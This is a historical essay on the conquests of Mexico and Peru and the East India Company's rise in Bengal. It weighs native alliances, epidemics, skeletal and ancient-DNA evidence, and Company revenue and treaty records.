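The Mexica adapted quickly. They made long spears for use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and sank a captured cannon because they had no powder for it. In one victory they killed 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 of their allies, according to Cortés in *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004). Many of the surviving allies then went home, but they later returned to Cortés. The usual explanation is that native priests had promised the Mexica a great victory within eight days and it did not come.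 Townsend notes that Cortés reported the arrival of another ship, with powder and crossbows, just before he reported that the surrounding peoples had come back to him.

Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521. Cortés estimated that more than 50,000 people had died there of hunger, disease and bad water. In the American Historical Association's extract *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, he describes posting Spaniards in the streets to stop his allies from killing the survivors who came out.

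### Peru: a captured ruler and a forty-year war

When Pizarro marched inland in 1532, the Inca empire was coming out of a war between two brothers, Huascar and Atahualpa. Barraza Lescano's *El tambo andino bajo el régimen colonial* reports that an official in Panama wrote to the king about the war on 21 October 1532, nearly four weeks before Pizarro captured Atahualpa. The letter is therefore evidence of division that does not depend on knowing who won.

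Atahualpa had just defeated his brother Huascar. He left most of his army outside Cajamarca and entered the square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. The ambush in which the Spaniards captured him shows what surprise and horses could do to a crowd in an enclosed space, but not whether 168 Spaniards could have beaten the Inca army in the field. For about eight months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity, including the order to kill Huascar, while his subjects collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July 1533.

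Many of Huascar's supporters, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered within living memory, saw an opportunity in the Spaniards' arrival. Cusichac and his fellow lords state that their people carried maize, potatoes, gold, silver and cloth to Pizarro at Cajamarca and received him as a friend. None of the porters came home, because the soldiers kept them as servants. When Pizarro reached the Jauja valley, the lords gave him 589 men and 437 women to serve his army, and he took them all away.

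The lords recorded gifts and loot separately. During that first stay they gave about 12,400 fanegas of maize (a fanega is roughly a bushel and a half), and the soldiers looted another 21,600. They gave about 13,300 llamas and similar animals, and the soldiers took 29,200 more. By the lords' account, their new allies stole nearly two thirds of this maize and more than two thirds of the animals.

Their claims about battles need more caution. They credit their men with killing the Inca general Quizquiz on two occasions. Guacrapaucar says he escaped into the Andes. Pedro Pizarro, a kinsman of the conqueror Francisco Pizarro, writes in *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* that the Spaniards never caught Quizquiz and that native people killed him later, near Quito.

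Francisco Pizarro installed another Inca brother, Manco, as ruler. The Spaniards in Cuzco robbed and humiliated him, and in 1536 he raised a general revolt. His army, which may have numbered 100,000, besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco for about ten months. The garrison's survival is the strongest evidence from either conquest for the importance of steel and horses, though the Spaniards also had thousands of native helpers, some of them Manco's relatives.

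Meanwhile, in the mountains, his general Quizo Yupanqui trapped one Spanish relief column after another in narrow passes. At Jauja the local lords sent 735 men to help a garrison of 30 Spaniards, and only one Spaniard escaped. Quizo then attacked Lima and died in the fighting. The two lists record 193 and 383 men from the valley on the Spanish side at Lima. These contingents were small compared with those at Tenochtitlan, and the valley probably mattered more for its food and porters than for its soldiers.

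Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains beyond Cuzco, where he and his sons kept an independent Inca state. It lasted until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca, when the Spaniards captured and executed its last ruler, Túpac Amaru. Manco's captains repeatedly attacked the Jauja valley, and one of them burned 1,000 houses. According to both lists, they did this because the valley's people had helped the Spaniards.

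### Investors, plunder and labour

The Crown licensed these expeditions but paid for little of them. A leader borrowed money, merchants and officials provided ships and supplies, and most of the men brought their own weapons and served for a share of the plunder instead of wages. After setting aside the king's fifth, the leader divided the plunder into shares, with extra for anyone who had brought a horse. At Cajamarca a horseman typically received about 8,900 pesos of gold and a foot soldier about half that, besides silver. The fifth applied to people as well, so when Cortés enslaved captives from the province of Tepeaca in 1520, he set aside a fifth of them for the Crown.

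Plunder ran out, and the lasting reward was an encomienda, a grant of the labour and tribute of named communities. Pizarro issued one to Lope de Mendieta in 1540. Khipu Field Guide's *Título provisional de la encomienda de Francisco Pizarro a Lope de Mendieta* transcribes its list of communities, which starts with the village of Hancomarca, its headman Cachaca and 65 Indians. Men who hoped for such grants needed a populated country under Spanish rule. Moctezuma's offer of yearly tribute might have suited the king, who would have received gold without a war, but it would have left most soldiers with very little.

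Cortés had a further reason to go on, because he could expect arrest if he went home with nothing. He had broken with Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who was both his superior and a partner in the expedition, by founding his own town at Vera Cruz and reporting directly to King Charles. When some of Velázquez's friends plotted to take a ship and warn the governor, Cortés punished them. He then had the remaining ships run aground, pretending that they were unseaworthy, so that nobody else could leave. He might be pardoned if he delivered an empire, and in 1522 Charles did make him governor of it. A commander in good standing could have gone home with Moctezuma's presents, but retreat was worth so little to Cortés that even poor odds of conquest looked better.

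Other investors were waiting to take the same risk. According to Pedro Pizarro, Pedro de Alvarado later landed in the north of the Inca empire with 500 men from Guatemala. Francisco Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro bought his fleet and equipment for 100,000 gold castellanos rather than fight him. An editor's note in *Letters of Cortes* says this was considered an enormous price.

### Who conquered whom

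The nineteenth-century American historian William Prescott described the conquests as the triumph of a few bold men with better weapons and a higher civilisation. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes the reaction against him, known as the New Conquest History, which relies heavily on sources in native languages. Matthew Restall, its best-known author, argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the conquistadors were not exceptional, that native allies and African auxiliaries did much of the fighting, and that the conquest was far from complete when its leaders declared it so. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, he attributes the Aztec defeat partly to Spanish steel, along with disease and political rivalries.

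Townsend considers technology more important than allies. She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but argues that technology, including ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons, kept those allies with them. If she is right, the alliances were partly a result of the Spanish advantage rather than a wholly separate cause. Her view fits the fact that the Tlaxcalans joined only after failing to defeat the Spaniards, and that towns changed sides after the Spaniards burned neighbouring towns. But the Tlaxcalans also stayed in July 1520, when the Spaniards had just been badly defeated and the survivors were at their mercy. The Tlaxcalans' hatred of the Mexica explains that choice better than Spanish technology does.

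She also holds that some European expedition was bound to conquer the Aztecs sooner or later. She mentions Hernando de Soto among those who repeated the feat elsewhere, but de Soto won his battles without conquering anything. Other expeditions would certainly have come to Mexico, as Narváez's and Garay's did, but it is much less certain that one of them would have succeeded against an alliance of the Mexica and Tlaxcalans.

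The allies were also using the Spaniards. In 1520 the lord of Guacachula invited Cortés to help him drive out the town's Mexica garrison. The townspeople captured the spies the Mexica had placed on the road, and were already storming the Mexica officers' quarters when Cortés arrived. The fall of Tenochtitlan in August 1521 ended a blockade of Tlaxcala that had lasted for generations, and a Tlaxcalan could reasonably have seen it as his own side's victory, won with some Spanish help.

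The Spaniards nevertheless ended up ruling, and the records suggest several reasons. The allies had each made terms with Cortés and had no other common leader. When smallpox killed the lords of Cholula and Tlaxcala, the survivors asked Cortés to approve the successors, which let him decide who ruled states that considered themselves his partners. Opponents of the alliance had nobody to turn to. When Xicotencatl left the army just before the siege, Cortés had him hanged, apparently without losing Tlaxcala's support.

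The allies also misjudged how many Spaniards there were. They could count the few hundred in front of them but not the thousands who might follow, and they could not send anyone to find out. News of Mexico reached Europe easily. The artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexican treasures in Brussels in July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell. In Fearon's terms, the Tlaxcalans made a bargain with a partner who was about to become much stronger, and nothing could force that partner to keep it. Tlaxcala did keep its own government and escape private encomiendas, but it had to petition the king to defend these privileges.

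The Spaniards began mistreating their allies sooner in the Jauja valley. Shortly after the siege of Lima, a Spanish commander, Alonso de Alvarado, led away 532 men as porters, loaded and in chains. When he met an Inca force, he unchained them so that they could fight. They won, and he loaded them up again. The Spaniards then spent much of the next decade fighting one another. The valley's people did not use the opportunity to throw them out, because Manco was still raiding the valley and they had more to fear from an Inca restoration than from either Spanish party. Guacrapaucar's list records what they supplied to one army after another. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, took so many porters by force when he rebelled that nobody knew the number, and the royal commander who defeated him took 5,691 more.

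## What bones, pathogens and population counts show about weapons and disease

Researchers can use skeletons and traces of pathogens in old teeth to check what participants in the conquests of Mexico and Peru wrote about who did the killing and what people died of. But the finds come from few places and are hard to date.

### Wounds in two cemeteries near Lima

*Violence and weapon-related trauma at Puruchuco-Huaquerones, Peru* (Murphy, Gaither and colleagues, 2010) reports on the skeletons of 258 people over the age of 15 from two cemeteries outside Lima. Forty-eight had injuries that showed no healing, which people must have received at about the time they died. These were 30 of the 120 skeletons (25 per cent) from the cemetery called 57AS03 and 18 of the 138 (13 per cent) from Huaquerones.

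European weapons probably caused only a few of these wounds. Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* describes five skeletons with such wounds, all from 57AS03. One man's skull had two holes with cracks spreading out from them, the kind of damage a slow early bullet would do. Another skull had three small rectangular holes in the back, much like those in skulls from an English battlefield of 1461, which suggests a steel spike. None of the bones had a sword cut. Most of the head injuries came from blunt blows, "probably from native weaponry like maces or clubs", according to the study, which Pringle quotes in *Francisco Pizarro’s Forgotten Army?* At Huaquerones, native weapons seem to have killed all 18 people with fatal injuries.

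Pringle favours the explanation that the Spaniards' native allies did much of the killing. If the people in 57AS03 died in the Inca attack on Lima in 1536, their opponents included men from the Jauja valley.

But the Spaniards may also have picked up native weapons, or Inca communities may have been fighting one another. Current World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* reports that Murphy considers fighting between Inca communities the most likely explanation for Huaquerones. If 13 per cent was the usual rate of violent death at the time, about 16 of the 30 injured people in 57AS03 would have died violently even without a Spanish war. European weapons account for about five of the other 14, so the case for local allies would rest on roughly nine skeletons, which is suggestive but limited evidence.

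The burials are also only loosely dated. Pottery and other objects place them between about 1470 and 1540, which covers the Inca civil war as well as the Spanish invasion. A skull broken by a mace, unlike one with a bullet hole, could therefore date from before the Spaniards arrived. Live Science's *'First Gun Victims' Discovered* explains that the archaeologist Guillermo Cock inferred the link to 1536 from the shallow graves, which suggested hurried burial during a conflict. PBS's *The Great Inca Rebellion* uses the finds to support the view that the Spaniards needed thousands of native fighters to defeat the Incas. That view is probably right, but the lords' lists from the Jauja valley are better evidence for it than the graves.

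The lack of sword cuts is puzzling because Spanish documents emphasize steel swords. Murphy points out that many of Pizarro's men were fortune-seekers rather than trained soldiers. A thrust into the belly may also leave no mark on bone, so the skeletons probably understate the injuries from swords and lances. Guns may have mattered less than swords or lances. The historian Blair Turner, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The first gunshot victim in Americas* (2007), says that the arquebus was inaccurate and mainly useful for shocking opponents.

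### Was the smallpox of 1520 a catastrophe?

The historian Francis Brooks argued that the first epidemic in central Mexico was a mild outbreak of smallpox, like those Europe regularly had. He thought the stories of mass death began with the Franciscan friar Toribio de Motolinía, who wanted Mexico's sufferings to match the ten plagues of Egypt, and that later writers copied him.

McCaa answered Brooks with sixteenth-century texts in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Some of them cannot have drawn on Motolinía, who did not reach Mexico until 1524. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the judge who later founded the failed settlement in Georgia, sailed to Mexico with Narváez in 1520 and wrote to Charles V that August that smallpox had done great harm there. Brooks denied that any source blamed smallpox for the death of the Mexica ruler Cuitlahuac, but native annals do, and so does Peter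 Martyr, who wrote in Spain and died in 1526. For the century before the conquest, annals record only epidemics that lasted for years. Yet several treat smallpox as the main event of 1520, and those of Tecamachalco mention smallpox but not the conquest.

The number of deaths is much less certain. Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces. A careless copyist changed this to more than half in most provinces, and Brooks relied on the copy. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, one of Cortés's men, testified that disease had killed more than a quarter of the native population and shortened the war. He was claiming a reward for his part in the siege, so he had little to gain by crediting disease. McCaa thinks between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range.

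Smallpox could be far deadlier in Mexico than in Spain even without any inherited difference in resistance. Most Spaniards caught it in childhood, so immune adults were always available to nurse the sick. In Mexico whole households fell ill together, and many people starved because nobody could bring them food. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 (6 per cent) died. In a settlement half as large that refused it, 163 people (74 per cent) died. Other differences between the two communities may have contributed to this large gap.

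McCaa has the stronger argument about whether there was a catastrophe. Genetics has not yet added any evidence to that debate. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has recovered a smallpox genome from an epidemic in the Americas.

### What smallpox could have done for Cortés

Smallpox reached the mainland with Narváez's expedition in April or May 1520, so it cannot explain how Cortés won over Tlaxcala or entered Tenochtitlan in 1519. It spread slowly inland over the summer and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out. Sahagún's informants remembered that it lasted sixty days in the city and greatly weakened the warriors. Cuitlahuac died in late November or early December. Cortés returned to the valley around the new year and entered the city of Texcoco unopposed.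 According to Bernal Díaz, this was partly because many of its warriors were still too weak to fight.

The smallpox epidemic came at a good time for the Spaniards, but it also struck their allies. It reached Tlaxcala before Tenochtitlan and killed the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin. Suppose each side could raise 100,000 native warriors, Cortés also had 900 Spaniards, and smallpox killed 30 per cent of the warriors on both sides. Cortés's force would fall from 100,900 to 70,900, and the opposing force from 100,000 to 70,000. Equal losses among the warriors would hardly change the balance, even if every Spaniard was immune.

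McCaa's evidence suggests that the losses hurt the Mexica more politically. Maxixcatzin died after persuading the Tlaxcalans to stay with Cortés, whereas the Mexica ruler Cuitlahuac died a few weeks before the new campaign. A new Mexica ruler normally raided the subject towns to make sure they obeyed. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for this, and Cortés detached the towns one by one, often by diplomacy. On this account, smallpox helped the Spaniards mainly by deepening the political divisions they were already exploiting, so it would have helped 900 Spaniards without allies much less.

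### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

Two later epidemics may have killed more people than smallpox did. The Mexica called them *cocoliztli*, a general word for pestilence. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives death toll estimates for all three epidemics.

| Epidemic | Timing | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1520 | The year before Tenochtitlan fell | 5–8 million |
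| Cocoliztli, 1545–48 | 24 years after | 5–15 million, up to 80 per cent of the native population |
| Cocoliztli, 1576–78 | 55 years after | 2–2.5 million, about half of those who remained |

These totals depend on how many people lived in Mexico in 1519, and the estimates that McCaa collects run from 4.5 million to 30 million. If the lowest is right, smallpox cannot have killed 5 million people in 1520. Blevins and colleagues put the combined deaths from the two later epidemics at 5 to 10 million. The percentages are somewhat more certain, since nearly all the estimates imply that the population fell by at least half during the century. Even witnesses disagreed about which epidemic was the worst. Sahagún, who said he had buried 10,000 people in one district in 1545, thought it was that year's epidemic. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of Tlaxcala, thought it was the 1520 epidemic, because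 more people were alive then to catch the disease.

The cause of cocoliztli is still unknown. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that it was a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, probably caused by a virus that rodents carried, though nobody has identified the virus. A royal physician who saw the 1576 epidemic described high fever, black tongues and heavy bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth, with death often within three or four days. The disease largely spared the warm coasts, where a disease from overseas should also have spread. Tree rings show that the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 both fell in the worst drought in 600 years, and that the 1545 epidemic began in a short wet spell. Drought may have crowded infected rodents together around the remaining food, and the rain may then have let them multiply and spread into fields and houses.

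Vågene and Herbig (2018) found a different possible cause in teeth from Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a town in southern Mexico with a cemetery from the 1545 epidemic. They compared DNA from the teeth with more than 6,000 bacterial genomes. Ten of the 24 people sampled from the cemetery had carried *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes a fever similar to typhoid. Five people buried before the Spaniards came tested negative. If the bacterium had been as common then, five negative results would occur only about 7 per cent of the time. But the study could easily have missed a rarer native strain, and its method could not detect RNA viruses, which include many that cause haemorrhagic fevers.

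Later work makes it more likely that the bacterium came from Europe, but less clear that it caused the epidemic. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* reports the lineage known from colonial Mexico in a soldier of the Spanish army. Guevara Flores, Bravo-Lopez and colleagues, in *Ancient genomic insights into Salmonella enterica Paratyphi C from Central Mexico*, found it in a young woman who died in Mexico City in the nineteenth century or later. Her strain and those from the 1545 epidemic diverged about 516 years ago, roughly when Europeans arrived. She did not die in a major epidemic, so people evidently carried the bacterium in ordinary times too. Blevins and colleagues add that cocoliztli killed faster than one would expect from *Salmonella*, and they call the evidence on its cause inconclusive.

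Finding a pathogen in a victim does not prove that it killed the victim. Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues (2021) recovered hepatitis B and parvovirus B19, both of African origin, from people in colonial burials in Mexico City, but could not tie either virus to cocoliztli or to those people's deaths (*Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*). *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* instead compares the immune genes of ancient Maya children with those of present-day Maya, and finds changes that fit selection by a colonial epidemic, possibly of *Salmonella*. Such changes suggest that many people died, but do not show in which year.

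The cocoliztli epidemic, whatever its cause, began 24 years after Tenochtitlan fell, so it cannot have helped Cortés take the city. It could only have affected whether Spain kept Mexico. A population that has lost half its people or more has fewer fighters for a revolt, and the survivors may be too occupied with survival to organise one. But depopulation also left the Spaniards with fewer workers and less tribute. In 1576 Sahagún feared that the native people would die out and the land would return to wilderness, because there were too few Spaniards to settle it.

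Spanish rule also caused some of the deaths. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think hunger and overwork under the encomienda left people more vulnerable to infection, and Vågene and Herbig suggest that forced resettlement may have worsened water supplies and sanitation. The total fall in population therefore overstates how much disease contributed to the conquest.

### Did smallpox kill Huayna Capac?

Disease may have played a larger part in Peru if it arrived before Pizarro did. Huayna Capac, the father of Huascar and Atahualpa, died in the north of the Inca empire between about 1524 and 1528, and his sons then fought over the succession. If smallpox killed him, a European disease helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

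The chroniclers disagree about the disease. Pedro Cieza de León wrote of a great smallpox epidemic at the time. Juan de Betanzos, whose wife had earlier been married to Atahualpa, described a skin disease that sounds more like scabies or leprosy. Others mention only a fever. All of them wrote decades later, and none had witnessed the events.

Whether smallpox could have killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac depends largely on when he died. The disease was already in the Spanish Caribbean and could have spread south from Panama, but it would have had to cross long stretches of sparsely populated forest, and a patient is infectious for only a few weeks. A death in 1528 is easier to explain, because Pizarro's first ships had visited the Inca coast by then. Huayna Capac's mummy might have settled the question, but the Spaniards took it to Lima and it later disappeared.

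Even if smallpox did kill him, his death from any other cause could have led to the same war, because the empire had no fixed rule of succession.

### Disease without conquest, and conquest without disease

De Soto's failure suggests that an epidemic among the defenders is not enough for conquest. His chroniclers describe towns in what is now South Carolina that a pestilence had emptied about two years before he arrived. He conquered nothing there, whether or not the disease was European.

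In tropical Africa, disease favoured the defenders. People who grew up there had usually survived malaria, and often yellow fever, as children, which gave them protection that newcomers from Europe lacked. The historian Philip Curtin calculated from army records that about 483 per thousand British soldiers in Sierra Leone died each year between 1819 and 1836, compared with about 15 per thousand for troops in Britain. At that rate, a garrison of 1,000 would shrink to about 270 in two years without fighting a battle. An expedition up the river Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans. In 1854 another expedition took quinine, a drug made from cinchona bark, as a daily precaution, and none of its Europeans died.

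European powers took most of the African interior only after about 1880. Quinine fits that timing, but the gap of some 25 years between its adoption and the conquest suggests that it removed an obstacle rather than supplying a motive. Disease had not kept Europeans out entirely, since the Portuguese held territory inland from Luanda, in Angola, from the late sixteenth century, with the help of African soldiers. Disease could also defeat a European army that had every other advantage. When Napoleon sent troops in 1802 to retake Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, from its formerly enslaved population, yellow fever killed so many of the soldiers that France lost the colony.

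India is the clearest evidence that conquerors did not need an epidemic among their opponents. Smallpox had circulated there for many centuries, so Indian adults were about as likely as Europeans to be immune. Malaria and dysentery killed Europeans in Bengal at a much higher rate than soldiers at home, though at a far lower rate than Europeans in Sierra Leone. The East India Company still conquered Bengal, with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, who were more used to the local diseases than its European troops.

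## Company and treaty records of the East India Company's rise in Bengal

The East India Company, a London trading corporation founded in 1600, fought two wars in Bengal about seventy years apart and lost the first. Its officials in India had to explain their actions to directors at home and later to Parliament. Their letters, minutes, accounts and treaties are much fuller than the records from Mexico or Peru, though the writers often had money or careers at stake.

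### Defeat in 1690, victory in 1757

In the 1680s Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the Company in London, decided to use force to get fortified bases and better terms of trade. This meant war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who ruled most of India. According to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, Child's expedition to Bengal had ten ships and six companies of infantry but no officer above the rank of lieutenant, so merchants took command. They drove the Mughal forces out of the river port of Hugli in October 1686. The governor's army then chased them downriver to an unhealthy island, where fever killed most of the remaining men. *The English East India Company at the Height of Mughal Expansion* (Hunt and Stern, 2016) describes how Mughal-allied forces on the west coast besieged Bombay for sixteen months from 1689 and almost totally devastated the island. The Company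 sued for peace and paid a fine, and in 1690 Aurangzeb let it resume trading.

The Mughals had a decisive advantage on land in this war, and Aurangzeb could probably have kept the English out of Bengal for good. But he was weaker at sea, where the Company's blockade was cutting into Bengal's customs revenue. Alivardi Khan, who ruled Bengal until 1756, also worried about the Company's strength at sea. When an adviser proposed attacking the Company, he replied that a grass fire on land was hard enough to stop, and asked who could put out a fire that started at sea and then came ashore (Welsch 2010, *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*).

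Alivardi's grandson and successor, Siraj-ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's settlement at Calcutta in June 1756. The settlement had about 500 defenders and enough muskets for half of them. Most of the officers fled after two days of shelling, and many of the men left behind were too drunk to stand the next morning. On 23 June 1757, Robert Clive defeated Siraj-ud-Daulah at the village of Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000.

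The Mughal empire that Child fought had broken up after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and its provincial governors, known as nawabs, had become effectively independent. Siraj-ud-Daulah therefore had no imperial army behind him. The Company's infantry was also better armed. Child's men had slow matchlock muskets and too few pikes to keep cavalry away while they reloaded, whereas Clive's had bayonets and light, quick-firing field guns.

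The empire had already broken up and the new weapons already existed when the Company lost Calcutta in a few days in 1756, so neither change can explain why it won a year later. In 1757 the Company had a different army, and some of the most powerful people in Bengal now wanted a new ruler. Clive's troops came from Madras, where the Company had spent years fighting the French and their Indian allies. Welsch argues that profits from trade in Bengal had helped pay for these troops.

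### The Plassey plot

The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading family of bankers, feared that Siraj-ud-Daulah would seize their fortune. They and Clive secretly offered to make Mir Jafar, one of Siraj-ud-Daulah's commanders, nawab in his place. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* describes how a downpour soaked the nawab's gunpowder, while the British had covered theirs with tarpaulins. The nawab's men assumed Clive's guns were useless too, and advanced into heavy fire. Mir Jafar, who commanded the nawab's cavalry, refused to join the battle. Twenty-two of Clive's men were killed, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

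The figure of 50,000 is therefore a poor guide to the force Clive's men had to defeat. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle".

Historians disagree about who arranged the plot against the nawab. Some argue that a political and economic crisis in Bengal drew the Company in, and that Indian conspirators invited it to help them. *The Road to Plassey*, an article by the historian Sushil Chaudhury in The Daily Star, argues that the Company engineered the plot and had to keep pushing the Indian conspirators to go through with it. The article draws mainly on the Company's own letters. William Watts, the Company's agent at the nawab's court, expected the conspirators to stay neutral, wait for the result and share the benefits if the British won. On 11 June the Company's committee in Calcutta decided to march at once, because if the nawab discovered the plot,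 the Company would have to "act singly against the united force of the country".

Clive set out with only promises from Mir Jafar. On 19 June he wrote that he would not cross the river to attack unless Mir Jafar joined him. If he could get enough grain, he would wait until the rains ended and look for another ally, perhaps the raja of Birbhum, the emperor's chief minister in Delhi, or the Marathas, a confederacy of warrior chiefs from western India.

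These letters are strong evidence that the British were doing most of the organising by June, but weaker evidence about how the plot began, because the bankers and generals had their own quarrels with the nawab. Clive and his colleagues also had a reason to emphasise their part in Mir Jafar's success, since they expected large presents from him.

Clive did not think he could win without local allies. Jean Law, who ran the French trading post near the capital, thought the British would probably not have dared to advance if Siraj-ud-Daulah had arrested Mir Jafar and the bankers. Instead, the nawab accepted Mir Jafar's oath of loyalty on the Koran, apparently hoping to keep his army together. Clive listed three others he could turn to if one ally failed him, which suggests that Bengal's fragmentation was part of a wider pattern.

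### Buxar and the right to tax

Mir Jafar could not meet the Company's demands for money, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Kasim. The new nawab tried to rebuild the government's finances and army, and objected when the Company's employees traded on their own account without paying duties. War broke out in 1763. Mir Kasim lost Bengal and allied with the nawab of Awadh, the rich state to the west, and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. In October 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, defeated a much larger allied army. Buxar was a harder fight than Plassey and is better evidence of what the Company's soldiers could do. European training alone does not explain the result, since the nawab of Awadh had also hired European officers.

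In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, in return for a yearly tribute. He had little hope of collecting those taxes himself. Six years earlier, Clive had suggested that Britain take sovereignty over Bengal, but the British minister William Pitt had discouraged the idea. The diwani brought in most of the money without a formal claim to sovereignty. The Company could now use Bengal's taxes to buy the Indian goods it shipped to Britain and to pay for a much larger army.

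### How revenue and soldiers fed each other

The Company used land taxes to hire Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys. The sepoys won territory and made landlords and neighbouring rulers pay, and the Company used this revenue to hire more sepoys. *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, by the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010), compiles estimates of the revenue that the Company and its rivals collected. The most powerful rival was the Peshwa, the minister in Poona who headed the Maratha confederacy.

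| Yearly revenue, million £ | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company territory | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| The Peshwa | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| All Indian states together | – | 14–21 | – |

The Company had about 3,000 men at Plassey and a standing army of 153,000 in 1808. Comparing these figures exaggerates the army's growth because the first counts only a single field force, but the growth was still very large.

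The Company did not spend a larger share of its revenue on war than its rivals did. Military spending took about 81 per cent of the Company's revenue in the late 1790s and about 80 per cent of the Peshwa's around 1780. Applied to the revenues of 1800, those shares would come to roughly £6.5 million for the Company and £3.2 million for the Peshwa.

Even so, taxes did not cover the cost of the Company's wars. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, where it competed with its rivals for loans at around 10 per cent interest. At that rate, a £1 million war had to bring in an extra £100,000 a year, after the costs of government, to pay the interest. The Company's debt rose from 120 per cent of its yearly revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. It could carry the debt because its revenue was growing. Interest and repayments took about a third of the Peshwa's net income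 in the 1760s, whereas the equivalent share for the Company fell from nearly 20 per cent to 12 per cent in the decade of its last war with the Marathas.

### Why rival states could not do the same

Indian rulers saw what European-style armies could do and copied them. They hired European officers, and Mysore, a powerful state in the south, made its own cast-iron cannon. Roy points out that military knowledge was converging while results on the battlefield diverged, so he looks for an explanation other than military knowledge.

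Bengal's fertile land partly explains the Company's rise. Bengal yielded about £52 in revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £33 in the Peshwa's territory in 1800 and £14 in Mysore in 1799. Collecting taxes and keeping order costs less when the same revenue comes from a smaller area. But the nawabs of Bengal had ruled the same land without coming to dominate India.

Roy also points to how Indian rulers paid for soldiers. They commonly rewarded commanders with the right to tax a piece of land, so a long war left the rulers with less revenue for the next one. Commanders who had paid for their own troops were reluctant to risk them and tended to leave when a battle seemed lost, which made defeat more likely. Many of the cavalry were irregulars who owned their horses and got no compensation if the horses died.

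The Company had come from outside and had no warrior families to reward. It paid regular soldiers from a central treasury, and later offered pensions to those who served long enough. Bengal's landlords collected taxes from the peasants and often kept armed men. The Company recognised their estates as property that they could defend in its courts, and auctioned the estates of those who fell behind on their taxes. The Permanent Settlement, a law of 1793, made this system general. Bankers and officials bought many of the estates, and the armed landlords soon disappeared. Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million a year under the last nawabs to more than £5 million some 25 years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase to taking more from landlords, since the land produced no more than before.

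Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore from 1782, also tried to bring taxation under central control. In his regulations, he warned officials against many abuses and reminded them that God had declared the liar a companion of Satan. Roy takes these warnings as a sign of weakness, because many officials held hereditary posts and Tipu could not easily replace them.

The Indian figures are much less reliable than the Company's, which come from accounts it prepared for Parliament. Two estimates of Maratha revenue from the time would raise the total for Indian states in 1800 to £28–32 million, but Roy considers them exaggerated. Still, revenue measures strength independently of who won. In 1764 the Company collected less than the Peshwa, and in 1779 one of its armies surrendered to the Marathas. It won the decisive wars from the 1790s onwards, by which time its revenue exceeded that of any single rival.

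Even by Roy's lower estimate, the Indian states together still collected about twice as much revenue as the Company in 1800. Combined, they could have outspent it, so the Company's wealth cannot fully explain why it won.

### Famine and the debt crisis of 1772

The people of Bengal paid heavy taxes to support the Company's army. After the rains failed in 1769, famine killed between one and ten million of them, depending on the estimate. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the population had died. The Company did little to relieve the hungry and kept pressing for taxes. Roy notes that the famine wiped out some of the Company's early revenue gains, but Hastings reported that collections in 1771 were already higher than in 1768. Officials had made the survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

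The Company nearly went bankrupt. Its directors had expected great wealth from Bengal, so they had raised the dividend and promised the British government £400,000 a year. But its army cost more than they had planned, and employees who had made fortunes in India sent them home through bills that the Company had to pay in London. When a banking crisis struck in 1772, the Company could not meet its debts and had to ask the government for help. In 1773 it received a loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament began to regulate how it governed India.

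### Allies who paid for the troops that controlled them

The Company enlarged its army at other rulers' expense. Under a subsidiary alliance, it stationed troops in an Indian ruler's territory and promised to defend him, and he paid for the troops but did not command them. *The Administration of Lord Cornwallis*, a chapter from an imperial-era British history, observes that such an arrangement preserved the dynasty but was incompatible with its independence.

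Awadh became dependent in this way after Buxar. Roy estimates that its payments to the Company for defence averaged about 74 per cent of its revenue around 1790. After these payments, the nawab could not afford a strong army of his own, so he needed the Company's troops even to collect taxes. When a ruler fell behind, the Company could ask for land instead of money. In 1801 it took about half of Awadh, and from then on received the taxes from that land.

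The *Administration* chapter blames the decline of such states largely on their rulers, who it says became idle because they had no invasions or revolts to fear. This account suited the British, who could cite misrule as a reason to keep control. But even a capable ruler would have struggled in a state that spent three quarters of its revenue on foreign troops.

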